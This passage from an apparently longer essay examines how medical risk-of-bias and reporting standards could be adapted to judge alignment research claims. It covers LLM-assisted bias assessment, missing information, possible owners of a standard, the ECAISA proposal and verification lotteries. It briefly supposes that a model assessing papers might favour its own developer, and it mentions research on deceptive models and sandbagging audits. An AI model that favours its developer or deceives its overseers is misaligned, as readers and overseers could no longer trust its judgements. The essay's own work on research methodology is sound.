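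Small errors on individual questions led to large errors in the overall ratings. The automated system rated 101 of 276 trials as high risk, whereas human assessors who had seen its suggestions gave that rating to 47. The strongest models also answered "no information" too often when the paper contained the answer. This error would be particularly unhelpful with alignment papers, where so many answers are already missing.

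*Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoBBR, a benchmark built from more than 500 biomedical papers. Models had to rate the risk of a named bias as low, high or unclear. GPT-4o had the best average F1, at only 42%. It scored 50% on bias in how trials assigned patients to groups, which papers often describe in a standard phrase, but 34% on selective reporting and 33% on deviations from the intended treatment. Human assessors also found this last domain the hardest.

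The benchmark tests finding evidence and interpreting it separately. GPT-4o found sentences covering 47.5% of the points in the experts' reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the experts' explanation from seven options 60% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Giving GPT-4o the correct sentences raised its rating score from 40% to 46%, although the intervals overlapped. Better searching alone would therefore not make these models reliable assessors.

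All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are far more capable, so the figures don't show the limits of current models. But two experts often disagree in their ratings, so even a perfect assessor would get a mediocre score when compared with them. For alignment papers, there is no set of expert ratings to compare with.

For now, models are best used to search the paper, appendices and code for relevant passages, leaving the judgement to people. When Chintalapati and colleagues asked assessors to vote on passages their system had found, 78% of the votes were positive, but the same assessors replaced 42% of the system's answers. Assessors should ideally write their own answers before seeing the model's, because its suggestions could influence them. It would also be wise to remove the laboratory's name from the paper, since a model might favour its own developer.

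### When most answers are "no information"

Half of the answers for the trait training were "no information", although the paper is more careful than most. The share would be higher for M. Rezaee likewise rated 55% of SRB-6's judgements unclear. With so many unanswered questions, the tool may mainly measure how much researchers write down.

In *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies of models that predict a dangerous blood-pressure condition in pregnancy. They decided against PROBAST-AI because they expected underreporting to dominate the ratings. Many of the studies were older than the tool and didn't report details such as tuning or safeguards against data leakage. The team used the original PROBAST instead, which also made their review easier to compare with earlier ones.

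Dropping the question about leakage between training and test data was reasonable for old studies, but leakage can inflate a model's accuracy whether or not anyone reports it. Without the question, the assessment looks more complete, but the results are no more reliable. Alignment assessors would have the same problem if they stopped asking about contamination because the answer was usually missing.

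Liu and colleagues kept a separate category for missing answers. Under PROBAST's rules, a study with no high-risk domain but at least one unclear domain is "unclear" overall. RoB 2 has no such category, so missing answers often lead to "some concerns", which can then mean either that the assessor found a moderate problem or that the paper omitted something. The trait training has concerns of both kinds. The concern about test recognition rests on a smaller gain with real users' prompts, while the concern about settings and seeds comes largely from missing details.

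Giving the number of unanswered questions beside each rating, as in the table above, seems more useful than adding an "unclear" category. That category would also separate these cases, but nearly every alignment paper might end up in it. With the count, a reader can distinguish "some concerns, 3 of 4 unanswered" from "some concerns, all answered", and the builders can use it to decide what to publish next.

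A serious objection to treating missing information leniently is that it rewards secrecy. M's builders would get a high-risk rating if they admitted that they tried ten versions on the test prompts, but only "some concerns" if they left this out.

The fairest response to missing information is to require a few facts before a domain can be rated low risk, unless the assessor can show that the fault wouldn't matter. These facts would include the number of versions tested, the number of training runs, what the judge model was given and whether anyone searched the training data for test items. The builders know all of these and could state them in a paragraph. If they leave one out, the assessor should ask an open question and allow a few weeks for a reply. If the builders don't answer, the assessor should note this in the published rating but not automatically rate the domain high risk.

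Sometimes a new test is the quickest way to settle the matter, because it can reveal what extra detail about the original tests could not. In the six preeclampsia studies that tried a model on outside data, the models detected only 68% of cases on average, and Liu and colleagues estimated that the detection rate in a new setting could be anywhere from 25% to 94%.

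## Who could own and enforce the standard

Method M's builders could replace many of the "no information" answers with one short paragraph, but at present nobody can make them write it. A risk-of-bias standard needs people to do four jobs: write the standard, supply the information, make the ratings, and impose a consequence if authors leave out information or claim too much. Medicine gives these jobs to different groups:

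| Job | Who does it in medicine | Who does it in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The CONSORT group for reporting, and RoB 2's developers for appraisal | Individual researchers, through proposals such as ECAISA |
| Supplying the information | Authors of trial reports | Authors and laboratories, largely as they choose |
| Making the ratings | Systematic reviewers | A few researchers, in small audits |
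| Imposing a consequence | Journals, which can reject a paper or demand changes | Conferences and journals, but without a shared standard for bias |

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what authors should include when they report a randomised trial. It dates from 1996, and the latest version has 30 items. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest revision. An executive group collected evidence and suggestions, then ran a three-round survey of 317 people, including 73 trial investigators, 47 journal editors and 17 patient representatives. Thirty invited experts discussed the results for two days, and the executive group settled the wording. People who build alignment methods could take part in a similar process without controlling it.

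Hopewell and colleagues stress that CONSORT is not a tool for assessing quality. Authors state what they did, and somebody else judges whether it caused bias. This arrangement seems good for alignment research too, since M's builders know how many versions they tried but have an interest in calling the resulting bias small. It requires two documents, a short reporting checklist for authors and a longer set of signalling questions for assessors.

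In medicine, though, systematic reviewers usually rate a trial after a journal has published it, which is too late for the journal to demand changes. Alignment researchers often release a preprint months before a conference decides whether to accept the paper, so assessors could rate the preprint in time to affect the decision.

### Whether endorsement by journals improved reporting

More than 600 journals endorse CONSORT. According to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, this typically means that their instructions to authors express support for CONSORT, recommend its use, or require it.

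*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reports than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were significant at the 1% level. One was for allocation concealment, which authors in endorsing journals described adequately 1.81 times as often (99% interval 1.25 to 2.61).

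This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that endorsement caused the improvement. None of the evaluations was randomised, and journals that endorse CONSORT may already have had more careful editors. Turner and colleagues also couldn't tell which journals checked that authors had followed CONSORT. Four of the review's five authors worked on CONSORT, three of them as leaders, so here too people were evaluating a method they had helped build.

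Requiring a completed checklist doesn't guarantee an accurate one. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) examined 12 randomly chosen trials from three journals that require the CONSORT checklist. Six needed a specialised version, which none of their authors had used. Of the other six, only one matched its own checklist on all six items examined. The sample is tiny, but these journals published the checklists beside the papers, so anyone could have noticed the discrepancies.

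Two later studies randomised manuscripts to extra checks. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) emailed peer reviewers a list of ten important items and asked them to check each one. They did this separately for trial results and trial protocols. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) had someone who knew CONSORT well check eight items and send the authors specific requests.

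| Extra check | Papers | Items adequately reported, with and without the check | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to reviewers, trial results | 243 | 69.3% and 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Reminder to reviewers, trial protocols | 178 | 46.1% and 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Expert check and requests to authors | 24 | 88% and 71% | 18 points (4 to 32), adjusted for starting scores |

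The expert's check appears to have worked much better than the reminders, but the comparison is rough. The expert study was small, took place at one journal and measured revised manuscripts rather than published articles. The journal rejected six of the 24 manuscripts after review, so the researchers assumed final scores for them, using eight minus the starting score. This gave the rejected papers an average of 5.3 out of 8, although nobody had revised them.

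Even so, the explanation is plausible. The expert had time set aside for the task and told authors exactly what was missing, whereas peer reviewers had many other things to check. The expert's check took 87 minutes per paper on average. At that rate, checking 100 alignment papers would take 145 hours, or about four weeks for one person. A conference could do this for papers with important safety claims, though probably not for every submission.

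### Comparing the possible owners

The ratings below are a rough judgement of what each candidate could do now:

| Candidate | Access to data and logs | Independence from builders | Competence | Coverage | Power to sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals | Low, beyond what authors submit | Fairly high, though some reviewers build rival methods | Varies with the reviewer | Submitted papers | High, through rejection |
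| Laboratories | High | Low | High | Their own work | High over staff, with little incentive to use it |
| Government institutes | High where a laboratory agrees | High, apart from their need for access | High in testing models | Mainly leading models | Low |
| Funders | Moderate, through grant conditions | Fairly high | Low, unless they hire assessors | Work they pay for | High over grant holders |
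| An independent review body | Low at first | High, if its funding is independent | Could become high | Any public claim | Low, apart from publicity |

None of the candidates is strong in every column. Laboratories know the most about their methods but also have the most to gain from a good rating. An independent body would be free to criticise but might not have access to the logs. Giving all four jobs to either one would therefore work badly.

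### Conferences and journals

NeurIPS already requires authors to submit a checklist with their paper. It covers limitations, experimental settings, error bars and computing resources, among other things, and authors can answer "no" if they explain why. In its guidelines, NeurIPS also tells authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments. For M, the answer could reveal abandoned training runs, although it wouldn't show whether the builders had compared them on the test prompts.

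A conference could ask authors who claim a safety benefit for the few facts that a low-risk rating would require, such as the number of versions they tested. The medical studies suggest that adding questions will achieve little unless someone compares the answers with the paper, so it would be better to ask only as many questions as the conference can check.

The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) could help in a different way, by giving a team that retested M and found no benefit somewhere to publish. Herrmann and colleagues note that TMLR welcomes reproducibility studies and values technical correctness over subjective significance. They also cite work reporting that reviewers of purely experimental papers at leading machine-learning venues often ask for a better application or a theoretical justification. A careful retest might offer neither.

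Herrmann and colleagues don't think new kinds of publication are enough, because researchers also need to value replication. They add that rerunning the same code and getting the same number isn't a full replication. In M's case, rerunning the code would reproduce the 8-point drop even if the judge model were biased.

The larger gap is work that never goes through a conference or journal. OpenAI, for example, published its audit of SWE-bench Verified on its own website. Many alignment results first appear in blog posts or in system cards, the documents that laboratories publish with new models. An editor can't reject a blog post, and a laboratory that dislikes a conference's requirements can publish elsewhere. Conferences are therefore well placed to penalize academic researchers, but much less able to penalize the companies whose claims may matter most.

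### Laboratories

Only laboratories have complete records of their training runs, abandoned tests and instructions to judge models, so their internal reviewers could compare a draft paper with these records before publication. They would catch honest mistakes, such as a baseline run with the wrong settings, and could do so without exposing trade secrets. But these reviewers work for the organisation that benefits from the claim, so their rating should at most be a first draft for someone else to check.

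A system card is a poor substitute for such a review. It typically describes how a finished model performed on tests, but someone assessing M needs to know how the model would have performed without M. A laboratory might report that its new model rarely deceives and credit this to a new training method, even though it also changed the data, the model's size and the system prompt. The test result could be accurate even if one of those other changes caused it.

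Outside evaluators working inside a laboratory could see much more. ANI, a news agency, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to embedded third-party evaluators and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this. Whether this helps to judge research claims will depend on the terms. The evaluators would need access to abandoned runs as well as final results, and a written right to publish. Ideally, the laboratory wouldn't choose the individual evaluators or decide whether to renew their contracts.

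Even when they work on good terms, evaluators who watch for dangers in a company's newest model may have no time to check a research paper about a small open-weight model. A laboratory could make checking easier by attaching a signed extract from its run logs to each paper. The evaluators could verify a random sample of these extracts.

Some records may be too sensitive to publish. ECAISA allows for this with four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with parts removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. M's training examples might teach people how to make a model deceive, so the builders could publish the number of overlapping test prompts and let one outside team inspect the examples.

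### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards agency in the Commerce Department. Both test models and develop guidance on evaluation, but neither is a regulator. They rely on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. CAISI's predecessor signed such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

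The institutes' staff have relevant skills. The UK institute has its own protocol for elicitation experiments, and its researchers helped run the auditing game on sandbagging. But much of the institutes' testing concerns abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or weapons development. Guidance from the international network of institutes also leaves out the kinds of test that most alignment claims rely on. Filling that gap would help in writing the standard.

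Rating individual papers would be more awkward for the institutes. If an institute publicly gave a laboratory's favourite method a high-risk rating, the laboratory might be less willing to give the institute early access in future. Governments can also change an institute's priorities, so a standard that depended on one might be dropped after an election. The institutes would do better to run the few tests that need confidential access and leave routine ratings to others. The UK institute also funds alignment research, so it could require its grant holders to publish the facts that assessors need.

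### Funders and an independent review body

Funders can act before a study begins, while researchers can still commit to a test set and write a plan. They could pay for a second team to write the test prompts, and hold back the final part of a grant until the researchers publish every result. Funders have less influence over companies that pay for their own research. A funder may want its projects to look successful, so it shouldn't make the ratings itself.

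A body modelled on Cochrane could own and enforce the standard. Cochrane's reviewers appraise trials from any source using common methods, even though Cochrane doesn't regulate trials or publish most of them. An equivalent for alignment could rate blog posts, system cards and conference papers. It would publish its answers to every signalling question along with the ratings, after giving the method's builders a few weeks to correct errors.

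Appraising claims would take a modest amount of staff time. One medical team needed six hours to appraise each trial. If each alignment claim took three times as long, 200 claims a year would need 3,600 hours, roughly the work of two full-time staff. Retesting methods would take far more resources, so the body should appraise many claims and commission retests of only a few.

Finding independent assessors would be harder than paying them. Alignment research is a small field, and someone with the expertise to judge M may have worked with its builders or developed a competing method. Some of the assessors could be statisticians and machine-learning researchers from other areas, advised by a specialist who doesn't vote. The body would also need several funders, so that no single funder could close it by withdrawing.

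Such a body would have no power over a laboratory that ignored it. Its ratings would matter only if others used them, for instance if a conference required authors to respond to a high-risk rating or a funder declined to support work that built on the result. Leaving the consequences to others would let assessors be frank, because their judgement wouldn't automatically end someone's grant.

### What existing rules already require

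Repeating the several documents developers already have to complete would be wasteful. STREAM is a standard for how model reports describe tests of dangerous abilities. Navaie argues that research meeting ECAISA's standards would satisfy many of STREAM's criteria, but that STREAM doesn't require preregistration or independent adversarial verification. A report that met every STREAM criterion could show how well a model answers questions about biological weapons, but it wouldn't help an assessor decide whether M reduces deception.

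*Eval Factsheets* comes closer, because it applies to evaluations of any kind. Researchers at Meta designed it as a 27-item questionnaire, with some items mandatory and others recommended. Authors state, among other things, who created the test, where its data came from and what kind of judge scored it. This would fill several gaps in M's record. But the factsheet describes the test rather than a comparison made with it, so two teams could use the same test and the same factsheet even if only one of them tuned its baseline carefully. Its developers also can't require anyone to use the form, so even the mandatory items apply only to people who choose to use it.

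Legal duties mostly apply to companies and the models they release. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce serious risks. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Act exempts models that people develop and use solely for scientific research, so a university team that fine-tuned a small model with an alignment method and published the result would normally have none of these duties.

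California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. This ban might occasionally cover a research claim about a company's own model, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Most biased results would be exempt because the researchers believe them.

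Laws requiring outside audits would have a similar limit. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its safety framework, ran the promised tests and kept proper records. This would not show that a training method caused an improvement unless the framework required a fair comparison. Navaie makes the same point about voluntary rules, arguing that an organisation could comply fully with the main standards and the EU code and still produce research that scores poorly on ECAISA.

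It makes sense for rules to concentrate on released models, because these can harm the public, while a method that fails in a laboratory does no damage by itself. But a company may use the research to justify a release, for example by arguing that M has made a model honest enough to work unsupervised. A regulator could then reasonably ask for a risk-of-bias appraisal of every result on which the argument depends. This would bring the important research claims under the law without regulating every paper.

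### ECAISA's three routes to adoption

Navaie explains that laboratories are unlikely to adopt a demanding standard one at a time, because the first to do so spends time and money on documentation and hostile replication while its competitors spend theirs on better models. No laboratory wants to go first, even though each might prefer that all of them met the standard.

Careful researchers may be at an even greater disadvantage because they also report smaller effects. Suppose two teams have equally good methods. One compares its method with a well-prompted model and reports a benefit of 3 points, while the other uses an untuned model and reports 8. Readers who look only at the headline result will prefer the second method, even though the first team put more work into its comparison.

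Navaie proposes three ways around the problem. The first is for conferences and journals to require replication packages, adversarial verification reports and records of uncertainty before accepting important safety claims. Everyone who wanted to publish there would then face the same burden.

This solves the problem for authors but creates a similar one for conferences, since the first to impose the rule may lose papers to its rivals. Medical editors dealt with this in 2004, when a group of leading journals jointly announced that they would require researchers to register trials. The main machine-learning conferences could jointly require a short list of facts. Navaie cites CONSORT as a requirement that works because publication depends on it. The evidence on checklists is less encouraging, and suggests that the conferences would have to pay people to check the answers.

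Under the second proposal, funders would set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. This largely avoids the first-mover problem, because the funders pay and the builders don't have to agree. A funder that spent $20 million a year on safety research would have $1 million to $2 million for verification. If a check like the 600-response test of M cost $20,000, mostly for skilled staff, that would pay for 50 to 100 a year.

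Grants would pay for fewer checks of large models. Repeating OpenAI's trait training, for instance, would require access to its starting model and a lot of computing power. Funders would therefore tend to support checks of methods that outsiders can run, and the claims of the biggest laboratories might get the least scrutiny. Competitive grants could also attract teams that want to embarrass a famous laboratory. A grant should pay the same whether or not the check supports the claim, and the verifying team should publish its plan before it starts.

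The third proposal is to add research requirements to regulatory codes, international standards and government purchasing rules. Binding rules deal with the first-mover problem most thoroughly within a country, because no competitor there can opt out. But Navaie accepts that regulators are too slow to rely on alone. Purchasing rules could work faster, although a government buying a chatbot will probably care more about how it behaves than about which training method caused that behavior.

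Navaie recommends starting with conference requirements and funding for verification. There is a case for starting with the funding, because a funder can begin without persuading anyone else. A few dozen retests would show which omissions predict exaggerated results, and conferences would then know which questions are worth making compulsory. However, early retests would be harder to run, because authors wouldn't yet have to release what a second team needs.

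All three routes could burden small teams. A large company can assign an engineer to prepare files for replication, but a doctoral student may have to spend a month on it. Navaie therefore suggests shared testing software, computing credits and conference staff to help authors prepare their files. The burden should also depend on the claim. Under ECAISA's four tiers, researchers doing exploratory work need only label their conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a simple record of uncertainties, while those whose results will justify a deployment must meet nearly every requirement.

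### Preventing box-ticking

Once a rating affects publication or funding, some people will look for the cheapest way to get a good one. ECAISA has seven measures to make this harder:

| Measure | What it discourages | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits of released files | Promising code or data that are missing or don't work | Complete files from a biased test |
| Independent verification by lottery | Claims that hold only when the builders test them | Claims that authors describe as less important |
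| Published file fingerprints | Unannounced changes after release | Selective choices made before release |
| A public channel for corrections | Ignoring known errors | Errors that nobody has looked for |
| A public log of withheld material | Using safety as a general excuse for secrecy | A weak reason that nobody challenges |
| Minimum contents for red-team reports | Vague statements that experts tested the model | A token attack described in full |
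| Disclosure of special access | Presenting a result as easy to check when it isn't | A result that outsiders still can't check |

(A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the code changes.)

The log of withheld material has the most detailed procedure. A committee of at least three people, including someone unaffiliated with the study, must record who might misuse the material and in what way, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether a partial release would be safe enough, and when to reconsider. The members sign a public entry, and outsiders can appeal to a new committee if they disagree. At least half of the new committee must have taken no part in the first decision. This procedure seems excessive for a file of test prompts but reasonable for a method of breaking a model's safeguards.

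The lottery is probably the strongest of the seven, because researchers can't know in advance which claims someone will retest. It deters a dishonest team if:

chance of selection × chance of detection × penalty > gain from exaggerating

If a conference retests 5% of claims and a retest exposes half of the serious exaggerations, a seriously exaggerated claim has a 2.5% chance of being exposed. To deter exaggeration, the penalty would have to be more than 40 times the gain. The risk is greater for a laboratory that publishes often. If it makes 20 such claims, the chance that retests expose at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, and the damage to its reputation could reduce trust in the other 19.

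Besides deterrence, checking a random sample of claims gives a fair estimate of the failure rate across the field. Verifiers would learn little about that rate if they chose only suspicious claims. If 12 of 30 randomly chosen claims failed, the estimated failure rate would be 40%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 58%. Researchers could also compare failure rates between claims with and without a particular fault, which would provide the evidence that the six domains still lack.

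As Navaie describes the lottery, only claims in the top two tiers enter the draw. Laboratories could still avoid verification by presenting their strongest claims as lower-tier ones, although Navaie argues that the lottery prevents this. For example, "M reduces deception" would belong in the top two tiers, but M's builders could call the work a contribution to research planning and put it one tier lower. The conference should therefore assign the tier itself, based on the wording of the abstract.

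Penalties should apply to false statements and to refusals to disclose facts, not to every failed retest. Suppose M really reduces deception by 8 points, and a second team retests it with a standard error of 3 points. The retest would miss statistical significance about one time in four. Punishing builders for failed retests would therefore punish many honest ones and discourage others from sharing their models. A high-risk rating that follows from honest answers should lead to a more modest claim in the abstract. If it led to rejection, builders would learn to disclose less.

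Nobody yet knows whether any of this would make alignment research more reliable. Navaie calls ECAISA a proposal rather than a validated intervention, and plans a trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory adopts it for one group of projects and compares them with another. Conferences could randomise papers, as the medical journals did with manuscripts. With about 80 papers in each group, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share that report how many versions the authors tested. Checking 80 papers at 87 minutes each would take 116 hours. The organisers would have to retest a random sample from both groups to find out whether the claims also became more accurate.
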